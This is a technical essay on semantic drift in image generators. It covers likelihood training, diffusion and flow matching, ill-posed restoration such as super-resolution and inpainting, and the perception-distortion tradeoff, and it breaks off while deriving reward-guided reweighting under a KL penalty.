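# Semantic drift in likelihood-trained image generators and its correction by reward-guided search

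## Image generators, inverse problems and what semantic drift means

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Most people use one by typing a description (a prompt) and getting a picture back. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's tools alone produce 4 billion images a week. The same kind of network can also fill in what is missing from a thumbnail, a blurred photograph or a picture with a hole in it.

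Semantic drift occurs in both uses. The image looks statistically normal, with believable textures, colours and edges, but it depicts something that the input does not support or that the true scene did not contain. One proposed remedy is to score each image with a number called a *reward*. The reward often comes from a second network trained on human feedback to predict which of two images people will choose. Developers then use the score to pick among a generator's outputs, or to retrain the generator so that it produces high-scoring images more often.

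### How generators learn from images

A generator amounts to a probability distribution $p_\theta(x)$ over images $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on the field, treats the training images as draws from an unknown distribution $p_{\text{data}}$ and training as the job of bringing $p_\theta$ close to it. The classic method is maximum likelihood: adjust $\theta$ until the model assigns the training images as high a probability density as possible. This is the same task as minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

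$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log p_\theta(x)] - H(p_{\text{data}})$$

The last term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on $\theta$, so only the average log-likelihood can move.

The density $p_\theta(x)$ is hard to compute because it has to integrate to one over every possible image, and nobody can evaluate that integral for an arbitrary network. The families of generator differ mainly in how they avoid this problem.

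Autoregressive models build an image piece by piece, with each piece conditional on the pieces before it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_i p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Each factor is a small distribution that the network can normalise directly, so the product is an exact likelihood. The price is slow, sequential generation. Normalizing flows get an exact likelihood by another route. They learn an invertible function $f$ that turns simple noise $z$ into an image, and the change-of-variables formula gives

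$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the determinant accounts for how much the function stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Invertibility restricts which networks will do.

Diffusion models give up the exact likelihood. Training takes a real image $x_0$, mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and asks the network to predict the noise. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*, a survey, write the usual loss as

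$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\!\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\; t\right)\right\|^2$$

where $t$ indexes the noise level and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (clean image) to nearly 0 (pure noise). To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps.

That formula contains no likelihood, but it is related to one. *A Variational Perspective on Diffusion-Based Generative Models and Score Matching* (Huang, Lim and Courville, 2021) showed that minimising the score-matching loss, which is closely related to noise prediction, maximises a lower bound on the likelihood. *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* (2023) then showed that the losses in common use are weighted integrals of such bounds, with one bound per noise level. If the weights change monotonically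 with the noise level, the loss is a likelihood bound for noise-perturbed copies of the images, which is close to but not the same as maximum likelihood on the images themselves.

Flow models, the fourth family, use a simpler recipe called flow matching. (They descend from normalizing flows, but their usual training loss never computes the determinant.) Training draws a straight line between an image and a sample of noise, $x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)x_0 + \sigma\epsilon$, and fits a network $v_\theta$ to the velocity along the line:

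$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\|v_\theta(x_\sigma,\sigma) - (\epsilon - x_0)\right\|^2$$

Generation follows the learned velocities back from noise to image. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) reports that diffusion and flow matching together dominate current text-to-image models, and names Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as flow-matching systems. With both methods, a developer can estimate the finished image before sampling ends. For a flow model, the estimate at any intermediate step is $\hat x_0 = x_\sigma - \sigma v_\theta$, which the developer can use to measure, for example, an object's colour.

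Papers differ on how closely the matching loss is tied to likelihood. *FAIL* (2026) treats a weighted flow-matching loss as the negative of a likelihood bound, up to a constant. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the KL divergence between two deterministic flows that includes squared error, a path-dependent term, and a term for the divergence of the velocity field, which is the rate at which the flow spreads probability out or concentrates it. The paper trains on the squared error alone and infers from its good results that the divergence term stays small. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the sampler. Huang and colleagues proved their bound for a process that adds fresh randomness at each step, while flow models usually follow a deterministic path. *FlowCPO* (2026) relates likelihood to the loss through two gaps, one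 in velocity and one in the gradient of the log-density, and squared error on velocities directly penalises only the first. *Improving Flow Matching by Aligning Flow Divergence* (2026) adds an explicit loss for the divergence but still lists efficient control of the KL divergence as an open problem.

Compression weakens the connection further. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) describes the standard layout of a text-to-image system: a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, the generator turns noise into a *latent* (a compressed array of numbers that represents the image), and a variational autoencoder, or VAE, converts between latents and pixels. The generator's loss applies only to latents. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), Wang, Yu and colleagues found that the VAE shifts colours as well as losing fine detail, and that the colour shift grows each time the same image passes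 through it.

So "maximum likelihood on pixels" is literally true of an autoregressive model or normalizing flow that runs on pixels, roughly true of a pixel diffusion model, and quite loose for a latent flow model such as FLUX. (What even an exact likelihood guarantees about the content of a picture is a separate problem.)

### Inverse problems

Repair work has a standard mathematical form. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Super-Resolution under Gaussian Measurement Noise* (2025) writes it as

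$$y = A(x) + n$$

where $x$ is the true image, $A$ is whatever degraded it, $n$ is noise, and $y$ is the measurement that remains. An inverse problem is the task of recovering $x$ from $y$. In super-resolution $A$ shrinks the image. In inpainting, the filling of holes, $A$ is a mask: as Janati, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods*, set it out, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each observed pixel and a 0 for each missing one.

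Both problems are *ill-posed*. Janati and colleagues use the word for problems in which the degradation destroys information, so that a whole set of images fits the measurement and exact recovery is impossible. *Proximal-Based Generative Modeling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026) adds that small changes in the noise may change the solution drastically. For example, suppose a thumbnail replaces each 8×8 block of a greyscale image with its average. Each block then supplies one equation for 64 unknown brightness values, which leaves 63 directions in which the block can change without altering the thumbnail. In inpainting, the measurement places no direct constraint on any pixel inside the hole. Solving either problem therefore means choosing from the set of images with $A(x) \approx y$, as *Injecting Measurement Information Yields a Fast and Noise-Robust Diffusion-Based Inverse Problem Solver*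 (2025) puts it.

The *posterior* says how plausible each choice is. By Bayes' theorem, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$,

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|y - A(x)\|^2}{2s^2}\right) p(x)$$

The exponential is large for images that reproduce the measurement when $A$ is applied to them. A generator supplies the prior $p(x)$, which is large for images that resemble the training data and fills in what $A$ destroyed.

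Some developers train a network directly on pairs of degraded and clean images. Others leave a pre-trained diffusion model unchanged and add a guidance term at every denoising step that pushes the sample towards agreement with $y$, an approach that Janati and colleagues survey. The exact guidance term requires an average over all the clean images that a noisy one might turn into, which nobody can compute in general. Diffusion posterior sampling, a popular approximation, replaces the average with a single estimate, and *Proximal-Based Generative Modeling for Bayesian Inverse Problems* points out that this pulls the samples away from the true posterior. Real systems therefore make errors in addition to the ambiguity left by the measurement.

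For example, a camera might capture a distant speed-limit sign as a tiny, blurred thumbnail in which the number could be "30" or "80". Given the thumbnail, "80" has probability 0.6 and "30" has probability 0.4, but the true number is "30". If both numbers reproduce the thumbnail equally well, the 3-to-2 odds come entirely from the prior, which is how common the two signs are in the training data.

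A sampler that draws perfectly from this posterior returns an "80" six times in ten. That picture will be wrong, even though it is sharp, has the right border and typeface, and shrinks back to the original thumbnail.

### What counts as drift

The wrong "80" is semantic drift because the true scene did not contain it, even though it fits the thumbnail as well as the true "30" does. Drift also includes content that the input does not support at all, such as an invented bicycle. For inpainting, Wang and colleagues define an object in the filled region as unwanted if it is outside the set of objects that the visible context, or any further instruction, supports. In practice, a person or a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) decides what belongs to that set. Such a judge can catch the bicycle by looking at the input and the output, but catching the "80" requires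 *side information*, meaning evidence beyond the measurement, such as a second photograph of the same road.

In *Preserve More Details*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe "content drift" in super-resolution, which closely matches semantic drift. In one of their examples, a house was restored as a pile of snow. They trace such errors to two causes. First, existing systems typically caption the degraded input automatically and feed the caption to the generator, so an unclear input produces a wrong caption and then a wrong picture. Second, latent compression discards fine structure from the input, so the generator relies more on its prior. Content drift also includes distorted fences, which count as semantic drift here only when the distortion changes what the picture depicts.

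"Hallucination" is the more common word for sharp, plausible detail that is wrong for the particular scene, but definitions differ on cases like the speed sign. *Hallucination Score* (2025) counts content that could not plausibly be present in the low-resolution input, and content that differs from the true image enough to be recognisably anomalous. A crisp "80" fits the input and looks in place, so it would probably get a low score. *VHA* (2026) counts any restored content that the true image does not support, which includes the "80". The definition of drift used here agrees with *VHA*.

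Blur is a different fault from semantic drift. A network trained with squared error to give one best answer returns the average of the possible images, which here is a smudge made of 60% "80" and 40% "30". The smudge is useless to a driver, but it doesn't show a false number. Wang and colleagues use this averaging to steer an inpainting model away from invented objects. They use a masked autoencoder, whose squared-error training makes its output roughly a mean estimate, and accept that the estimate is blurry. Low image quality is also distinct from semantic drift. *Hallucination Score* notes that a blurry enlargement can be a poor image without containing a hallucination, and a wrong "80" can be an excellent image.

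Drift in this sense happens in a single pass, as with the speed sign, although the word suggests a gradual process. *The Telephone Game* (Mollah, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic drift" for the gradual loss of meaning as a model repeatedly turns text into an image and the image back into text. One of its chains began with a suitcase to the left of a banana, and by the fifth generation the model could no longer draw a convincing suitcase. Another gradual change can set in when developers retrain generators on earlier generators' output.

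Before image researchers adopted the term "semantic drift", *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) used it to describe software agents that stopped using words in their literal meanings, for example by saying "tree" to mean the ground. Recent papers on images define semantic drift in different ways and attribute it to different causes.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Guided Dual Latent Steering for Inversion Problems*, study restoration by inversion, which finds a latent from which the generator can rebuild a given image. They argue that steering this process mainly by agreement between pixels can lose the meaning of the picture, so their method adds a second path steered by a text prompt. They count blur and lost detail as drift, and they measure overall fidelity. On eightfold super-resolution of faces, the method reached 33.00 decibels of PSNR, a measure of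 pixel accuracy, against 32.60 for the best competitor. On LPIPS, a distance between network features, it was slightly worse than the best method (0.341 against 0.335, lower being better). Neither metric would change much if a few altered pixels turned a "30" into an "80". The prompts that worked best were short and factual, such as "green sea turtle under daylight", which gives the system side information by identifying the animal as a turtle.

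Mohamed, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Sem-DPO*, blame preference optimisation. In their setting a language model rewrites the user's prompt so that the resulting image will please people more, and it learns to do so from pairs of preferred and rejected prompts. The drift happens in the text. They define it as the cosine distance between the embeddings (numerical representations) of the original prompt $x$ and the rewritten prompt $y$,

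$$d(x,y) = d_{\cos}\big(e(x), e(y)\big)$$

and call it significant once it reaches a threshold that the user sets. Their fix multiplies each training pair's contribution by $\exp(-\alpha d)$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength, so that preferred prompts far from the original count for less. Compared with ordinary preference optimisation, it raised similarity to the prompt by 8–12% and predicted human preference by 5–9%. The awkward part, for anyone who hopes to cure drift with human feedback, is that here the optimisation for preference produced the drift in the first place.

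Kamali, Azam and colleagues (2026) define drift in *ODC* as any departure of the image from its text prompt, such as a missing subject, the wrong material on an object, or the wrong spatial arrangement. Their method generates an image, embeds the image and prompt in a shared space, and subtracts one vector from the other. It then isolates the part of the difference that is unrelated to the prompt and generates again with that part suppressed. This raised the CLIP score, a standard measure of agreement between image and text, by up to 5.4%. Under this definition, the prompt is the only standard, since there is no true scene to compare the image with. An "80" and a "30" match the prompt "a speed-limit sign" about equally well, so this kind of correction has no basis for changing one to the other.

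## What the mathematics of likelihood guarantees about meaning

The KL divergence between the true distribution of images and a generator's distribution is zero only when the two are identical. A generator that reached zero would therefore produce five-fingered hands exactly as often as they appear in real photographs. If the generator works from a prompt or a measurement, reaching zero would mean that its outputs for each input are samples from the true conditional distribution.

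Likelihood also gives a guarantee for generators that merely come close. Let $r(x)$ be any score between 0 and 1 for a property of an image, such as whether a hand has five fingers. Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta}[r]\,\right| \;\le\; \mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{data}},p_\theta)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

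where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap in average score that any such property can show. The divergence is in nats, the unit that comes with natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats). For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the error to 0.1, so if 95% of real photographs of hands show five fingers, at least 85% of generated ones do too. Nobody has to name the property in advance, and it can be as subtle as one likes.

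Real divergences are too large for Pinsker's inequality to be useful. Two average scores can't differ by more than 1, so the inequality is informative only when the divergence is below 2 nats. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 values. If a generator falls short of the true distribution by just 0.01 bits per value, the total is 1,966 bits, or about 1,360 nats, and the inequality limits the error only to 26. A related bound, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, never exceeds 1, but at 1,360 nats it is so close to 1 that it is also uninformative. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the generator would have to come within about 0.00000015 bits per value of the true distribution.

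Nobody could confirm that a generator was that close, either, because computing the divergence requires the entropy of the data, which is unknown for natural images. With an exact-likelihood model, a developer can tell that one version beats another by 0.01 bits per value, but not how far the better version is from the true data distribution.

### How few bits meaning takes up

An empty bound leaves open whether generators get content wrong, so it helps to work out how much an error in content lowers the likelihood.

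Suppose a prompt specifies whether a road sign reads "30" or "80", and the two are equally common in the data. A generator that ignores this part of the prompt but is otherwise perfect draws the wrong number half the time. It therefore gives each real image half the density it should, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 2$, or 1 bit per image. This is about 0.000005 bits per value.

Pinsker's inequality is fairly tight in this case, since a gap of 1 bit limits the error to 0.59 and the true error is 0.5. The bound is uninformative for whole images because pixels account for so many more bits than content does. A second generator that always draws the right number but models camera noise worse by 0.0001 bits per value loses about 20 bits per image, so it ranks below the generator that ignores the number. Likelihood training still rewards correct content, and with enough data and capacity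 an optimiser should eventually gain the missing bit too, but a developer who watches only the likelihood would have a hard time noticing whether it had.

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, give an extreme version of this argument, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a very good model $p$ and a terrible one $q$, such as white noise, and build a generator that uses $p$ 1% of the time and $q$ 99% of the time. Its log-likelihood on any image satisfies

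$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)\right]\;\ge\;\log p(x)-\log 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\log 100\approx 4.61$ nats per image compared with $p$ alone, even though 99% of the images it generates are noise. On CIFAR-10, a small standard dataset of 32×32 images, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats.

Conversely, a lookup table that returns training images with imperceptible noise produces convincing pictures but has a very poor likelihood on new images. Theis and colleagues concluded that likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent for high-dimensional images. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the mixture argument and proposes measuring the rate of errors sample by sample instead of judging the distribution as a whole.

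There is an important exception for repair tasks, which Theis and colleagues point out themselves. Suppose that the mixture has to fill a hole in a photograph whose visible pixels are $y$. By Bayes' theorem, the weight on the good model becomes

$$\alpha=\sigma\big(\ln p(y)-\ln q(y)-\ln 99\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. White noise gives real pixels an extremely low density, so $\ln p(y)$ is far larger than $\ln q(y)$ and $\alpha$ is almost exactly 1. The mixture then fills the hole about as well as $p$ would. A generator can produce terrible pictures from scratch and still be good at inpainting.

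This correction works only because white noise fits the pixels so badly. If we replace the noise with a copy of $p$ that has the "30" and "80" signs swapped, and a blurred thumbnail fits both numbers equally well, then the two components give the thumbnail the same density and $\alpha$ stays at 0.01. The loss in log-likelihood is still at most 4.61 nats. Visible pixels therefore offer much less protection against a component that gets textures right but meanings wrong than against one that gets textures wrong, and the former is the case that matters for semantic drift.

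### Errors that a perfect model still makes

All of these are *estimation errors*, meaning that the generator's distribution differs from the true one. Better training could in principle remove them. In an ill-posed inverse problem, though, some drift comes from ambiguity in the measurement and would occur even with a perfect model.

Among thumbnails like the one in the road-sign example, 60% of the true signs read "80" and 40% read "30". A perfect posterior sampler draws its number independently of the true one, so it is wrong with probability $0.6\times0.4+0.4\times0.6=0.48$. Always answering "80" is wrong 40% of the time, and no method that uses only the thumbnail can do better. The table compares these two rules with the one that minimises squared error, in units where the squared distance between the two pictures is 1.

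| Rule | Output | Wrong number | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw from the posterior | "80" or "30", at 60/40 | 48% | 0.48 |
| Always take the likelier reading | "80" | 40% | 0.40 |
| Minimise squared error | a blend, 60% "80" and 40% "30" | shows neither | 0.24 |

A higher likelihood can't reduce the error here, because the posterior is already exact. A reward based only on the thumbnail and the restored picture can reduce it from 48% to 40%, but any further reduction requires side information. At 40%, every restored sign of this kind reads "80", so the "30" signs disappear from the output.

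Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that a conflict of this sort is unavoidable in general. They distinguish *distortion*, the average dissimilarity $\Delta$ between the restored image $\hat X$ and the true one $X$, from *perceptual quality*, which is how closely the distribution of restored images matches that of natural images. If total variation is used to compare the distributions, an ideal observer could tell restored images from real ones with a success rate of $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$. Perceptual quality does not depend on the true scene, so a method that discarded the measurement and returned a random real photograph would have perfect perceptual quality.

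Blau and Michaeli then ask how realistic a method's restored images can be if its average distortion may not exceed $D$. They define $P(D)$ as the smallest divergence between the distributions of restored and natural images that any such method can reach. For any distortion measure and any divergence that is convex in its second argument, $P(D)$ is convex and never rises as $D$ increases. A method near this bound can therefore improve its distortion or its realism only by worsening the other. Replacing pixel error with a measure based on neural-network features doesn't remove the tradeoff, although they found it less severe for measures that capture semantic similarity. None of the 16 super-resolution methods they compared at fourfold enlargement had both the lowest distortion and the best perceptual quality.

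For squared error, the paper also calculates how much error realism adds. Sampling from the posterior gives perfect perceptual quality at exactly twice the minimum squared error, which is the 0.48 against 0.24 in the table. The paper's comparison of real systems found roughly the same factor, with the methods that had the best perceptual scores showing nearly $\sqrt2$ times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones.

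The single most probable image may not have the most probable meaning, so choosing it can go wrong in a way that the road sign example does not show. Blau and Michaeli mixed 54,000 images of handwritten digits with 5,400 blank images, added noise, and computed the most probable original. As the noise increased, blanks came to dominate the answers, even though a digit was ten times as likely as a blank under the prior. The blanks are all the same image, which therefore has about 9% of the prior probability, while the digits' share is spread over 54,000 different images.

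Posterior sampling isn't always the most accurate way to look realistic, either. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, showed that other methods with perfect perceptual quality often have lower distortion. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives their formula for squared error:

$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,\,0\}\big)^2$$

Here $D^*$ is the minimum squared error, which the posterior mean achieves. $P$ is the Wasserstein-2 distance between restored and natural images, which is roughly how far the first set must move to become the second. $P^*$ is that distance for the posterior mean. Interpolating between the posterior mean and a perceptually optimal method gives every point on the frontier.

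The error can fall because the proportion of "80"s has to be right only across all thumbnails, not for each one. Suppose that half of the thumbnails give "80" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.3, so that 60% of all true signs read "80". Posterior sampling is wrong on 18% of the first group and 42% of the second, or 30% overall. If the restorer instead answers "80" for every thumbnail in the first group and for a random 20% of the second, its output still contains the correct 60% of "80"s, but the error falls to 24% (matching the formula, $D^*+(P^*)^2=0.15+0.09$). Always choosing the likelier reading would lower the error to 20% but produce too few "80"s. According to *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2024), many photo-realistic restoration methods aim for posterior sampling, so they probably accept more error than realism requires.

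Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, reach a similar conclusion by way of uncertainty. They define the inherent uncertainty of an inverse problem as

$$N=\frac{\exp(2h/m)}{2\pi e}$$

where $m$ is the number of values in the image and $h$ is the entropy that the true image still has once the measurement is known. They apply the same formula to a method's error, $\hat X-X$, and prove that perfect perceptual quality requires at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The Gaussian case shows where the factor comes from. If the posterior for a pixel is a bell curve with variance $v$, the truth is one draw from it and the restored value is another, and the difference between two independent draws has variance $2v$. Unlike Blau and Michaeli, they compare the distributions separately for each measurement. Only posterior sampling counts as perfect by that standard,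 which rules out the trick with the two groups of thumbnails.

Cohen and colleagues also tested the theory on fourfold super-resolution and inpainting, and no method they tried combined low uncertainty with high perceptual quality. Since nobody can estimate the entropy of whole images reliably, they used an upper bound computed from the covariance of the errors.

They treat rising uncertainty as rising hallucination, which seems hasty for errors of meaning. Adding one bit of ambiguity, such as whether a number is "30" or "80", to a 196,608-value image multiplies $N$ by $2^{2/196608}$, an increase of 0.0007%. The measure must therefore mostly reflect uncertainty about texture, as likelihood does, and for the same reason. Counting semantic errors directly is also difficult. *HalluGen* (2025) notes that analysing hallucinations depends on labelled examples, and that the experts needed to label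 them often disagree.

### Why likelihood training spreads probability too widely

Models trained by maximum likelihood tend to err by putting probability on unrealistic images rather than by missing real ones. The loss on a real image, $-\log p_\theta(x)$, grows without limit as the density the model gives that image approaches zero. By contrast, a generator that puts 10% of its probability on pictures that no camera would produce increases its loss by only $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits per image.

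When a model trained for likelihood lacks the capacity to fit every cluster of real images, or mode, closely, it spreads probability over all of them and the space between them. *Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this *mode covering*. Theis and colleagues demonstrated it by fitting a single Gaussian to data with several clusters. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the data form two narrow bell curves, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The single bell curve with the highest likelihood is centred at 0 and has a standard deviation of about 3.04. Its density peaks where there is almost no data, and only 32% of its samples fall within 1 unit of either centre, compared with 95% of the data.

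Minimising other measures of distance leads to a different compromise. When Theis and colleagues minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, on which generative adversarial networks (GANs) are based, the fitted Gaussian covered one cluster and missed the rest. The samples then look right but lack variety, which may be acceptable to someone who wants one plausible picture.

The remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose starts from a trained generator and keeps a frozen copy of it, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The ratio of the two densities serves as a classifier that separates real images from the frozen copy's samples:

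$$d_\theta(x)=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)$$

Training this classifier raises the generator's density on real images and lowers it on the samples, which directly penalizes misplaced probability. On ImageNet at 512×512, this training reduced the Fréchet distance (FID) of a leading diffusion model from 1.96 to 1.26, and each round took less than 1% of the original training epochs. An autoregressive model also improved, from 1.92 to 1.73 at 256×256. Autoregressive models train on an exact likelihood, so the shortcomings of matching losses can't fully explain these improvements.

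These gains fit the mode-covering account well, since only the objective changed and the architecture stayed the same. But FID compares feature statistics over large sets of images, and better textures alone could improve the score, so it is unclear from these gains how much of the improvement was semantic.

Detailed prompts add an estimation problem unrelated to model capacity. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards Are Enough for Fast Photo-Realistic Text-to-image Generation*, observe that modern captions are so detailed that no two training images share one. A generator therefore has to learn the distribution of images for each caption from a single example and whatever it can infer from similar captions. They argue that estimating this conditional distribution may be ill-conditioned, meaning that small changes in the data could change the estimate a lot. When a caption describes several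 objects and attributes, a single image can't show which of its details the caption requires and which are accidental.

### What a low matching loss certifies

Most current text-to-image models train on a matching loss, so even the guarantee from Pinsker's inequality does not directly apply to them. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) examines what a low matching loss does guarantee. The paper takes a score $r$ between 0 and 1, such as one for whether an object is well formed, and compares its average over generated images (distribution $p$) with its average over real ones (distribution $q$). It assumes a deterministic sampler that follows the learned velocity $v$ from pure noise at time $t=0$ to a finished image at $t=1$. If $v$ equals the ideal velocity $v^*$ everywhere, the two averages are the same, so the case of interest is a small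 but nonzero error.

Their Proposition 3.1 shows that a low training loss does not guarantee a high score. Suppose that the score $r$ is at most $\eta$ in some region of image space. Then for any $\varepsilon>0$ and $\delta>0$, there is a velocity field whose mean squared error on the training distribution is at most $\varepsilon$ at every time, but whose samples have an average score of at most $\eta+\delta$. For example, if the region consists of images with malformed hands, a generator can have an arbitrarily low loss and still produce almost only such images.

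The proof relies on a difference between training and sampling. The loss measures the model's errors at noisy versions of real images, while the sampler starts from noise and follows the velocities the model predicts. An early error can move the sample into a region where noisy training images are rare, so further errors there hardly affect the loss.

One of their constructions is simple enough to work through. Let the data be one-dimensional and tightly concentrated, with standard deviation $\tau$, and let $\rho(t)$ be the standard deviation of the noisy training data at time $t$. Add to the ideal velocity an outward push of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,x/\rho(t)$. The mean squared error on the training data is then exactly $\varepsilon$ at every time. But the push compounds along the path, and the samples end up too spread out by a factor of

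$$\exp\!\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}\int_0^1\frac{dt}{\rho(t)}\right)$$

With the straight-line schedule of flow matching, $\tau=0.001$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is about 2.1. (An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is roughly 1% of the variance of the velocities the network has to predict.) A score that accepts anything within two standard deviations of the centre would pass 95% of the real data and 65% of the samples. The factor grows without limit as $\tau$ shrinks, but slowly, so at this error level only an extremely concentrated target would cause complete failure.

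The general proof uses a thin shell in image space that contracts over time towards the low-scoring region and pushes every sample it meets along with it. At any one moment, very few training images lie inside the shell, so a thin enough shell adds almost nothing to the loss. But the sampler's points stay in the shell once it reaches them, and by the end nearly all of them are in the low-scoring region. Ordinary training seems very unlikely to produce such a field, but the proposition shows that the loss alone can't rule it out.

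Proposition 3.2 gives a positive result under stronger assumptions. If the velocity error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every point and every time, then

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\mathbb{E}_q[r]\,\right|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,L_r\,\frac{e^{L_v}-1}{L_v}$$

Two paths start from the same noise, one following the ideal velocity and the other the learned velocity. The distance between them grows at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$ plus $L_v$ times the current distance, where $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in the learned velocity and $L_v$ bounds how sharply the ideal velocity changes with position. Integrating from $t=0$ to $t=1$ gives a final distance of at most $\varepsilon(e^{L_v}-1)/L_v$. The factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ is 1.7 for $L_v=1$, about 29 for $L_v=5$ and about 2,200 for $L_v=10$.

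The remaining factor, $L_r$, is the most that the score can change per unit of Euclidean distance between images. For average brightness it is tiny. For hands and animal faces, Beltran-Velez and colleagues expect it to be very large in pixel space, because a few edge pixels can determine whether a hand or face looks well formed. Suppose that altering 100 values by 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1, turns a good hand into a bad one. The distance between the two images is 2, so $L_r$ is at least 0.5. Even with a mild $L_v$ of 1, keeping the error in the average score below 0.1 would then require $\varepsilon\le0.12$ for the whole image. Spread over 196,608 values, that is a typical error of 0.00026 per value, about a fifteenth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A strict yes-or-no score jumps at the boundary, so it has no finite $L_r$ and the proposition doesn't apply.

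A better proof wouldn't improve the bound much, because in some constructed cases the error is about as large as the bound allows. The assumption is also hard to meet. Training lowers an average error over noisy real images, whereas the proposition requires a small error everywhere. A second version of the proposition requires only a small average error, but that average is over the points the sampler visits, and the usual loss doesn't measure that either. As the learned velocity approaches the ideal one, the useful part of each training gradient shrinks towards zero while the random part doesn't, so $\varepsilon$ may stop falling well before it is small enough.

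These worst-case results concern matching losses and deterministic samplers. Beltran-Velez and colleagues say it is unclear how far Proposition 3.1 extends to samplers that add fresh noise at each step, where a bound on the KL divergence between whole sampling paths can restore a Pinsker-type guarantee. They present the theory as a list of possible failure modes, and their experiments, in which training on a reward improved all four generators they tried, suggest that some of these failures occur in practice. Neither proposition applies to exact likelihood. Pinsker's inequality contains no $L_r$ or $L_v$, so a sufficiently small KL divergence would guarantee well-formed hands as firmly as average brightness, but the divergence would have to fall from 1,360 nats to below 2.

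## How learning from human feedback becomes a search over outputs

A wrong number on a road sign hardly changes an image's likelihood, but if people can tell it is wrong, it can determine which of two pictures they choose. Mathematically, training on such choices reweights the images that the generator already produces. Restoring a degraded photograph is the same kind of problem.

### From comparisons to a reward

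Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a survey, trace the method from language models to image generation. A developer starts by collecting comparisons. For a prompt or measurement $c$, the generator makes two images and a person chooses one of them, $x^+$, over the other, $x^-$. A network then learns to give each image a score $r(c,x)$ that predicts these choices. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

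$$P(x^+ \text{ preferred to } x^- \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(c,x^+)-r(c,x^-)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If one image scores 1 higher than another, people should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores 2 higher, 88% of the time. Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, write the loss as

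$$L(\psi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(c,x^+,x^-)}\log\sigma\big(r_\psi(c,x^+)-r_\psi(c,x^-)\big)$$

where $\psi$ stands for the reward network's parameters. Only differences between scores for the same $c$ matter here, so the reward has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every image for one prompt would fit the comparisons equally well.

The developer then looks for a new distribution over images, $q$, with a high average reward. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original generator $p$:

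$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

From here on, the formulas leave out $c$. The number $\beta$ sets how much the average reward must rise, per nat of divergence from the original generator, for a change to be worthwhile. At $\beta=0.5$, for example, a change that adds 1 nat of divergence has to raise the average reward by more than 0.5.

### Why the optimum is a reweighting

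Writing out the KL divergence merges the two terms of the objective into one:

$$J(q)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator doesn't integrate to one, but dividing it by the constant $Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[e^{r(x)/\beta}]$ gives a proper distribution:

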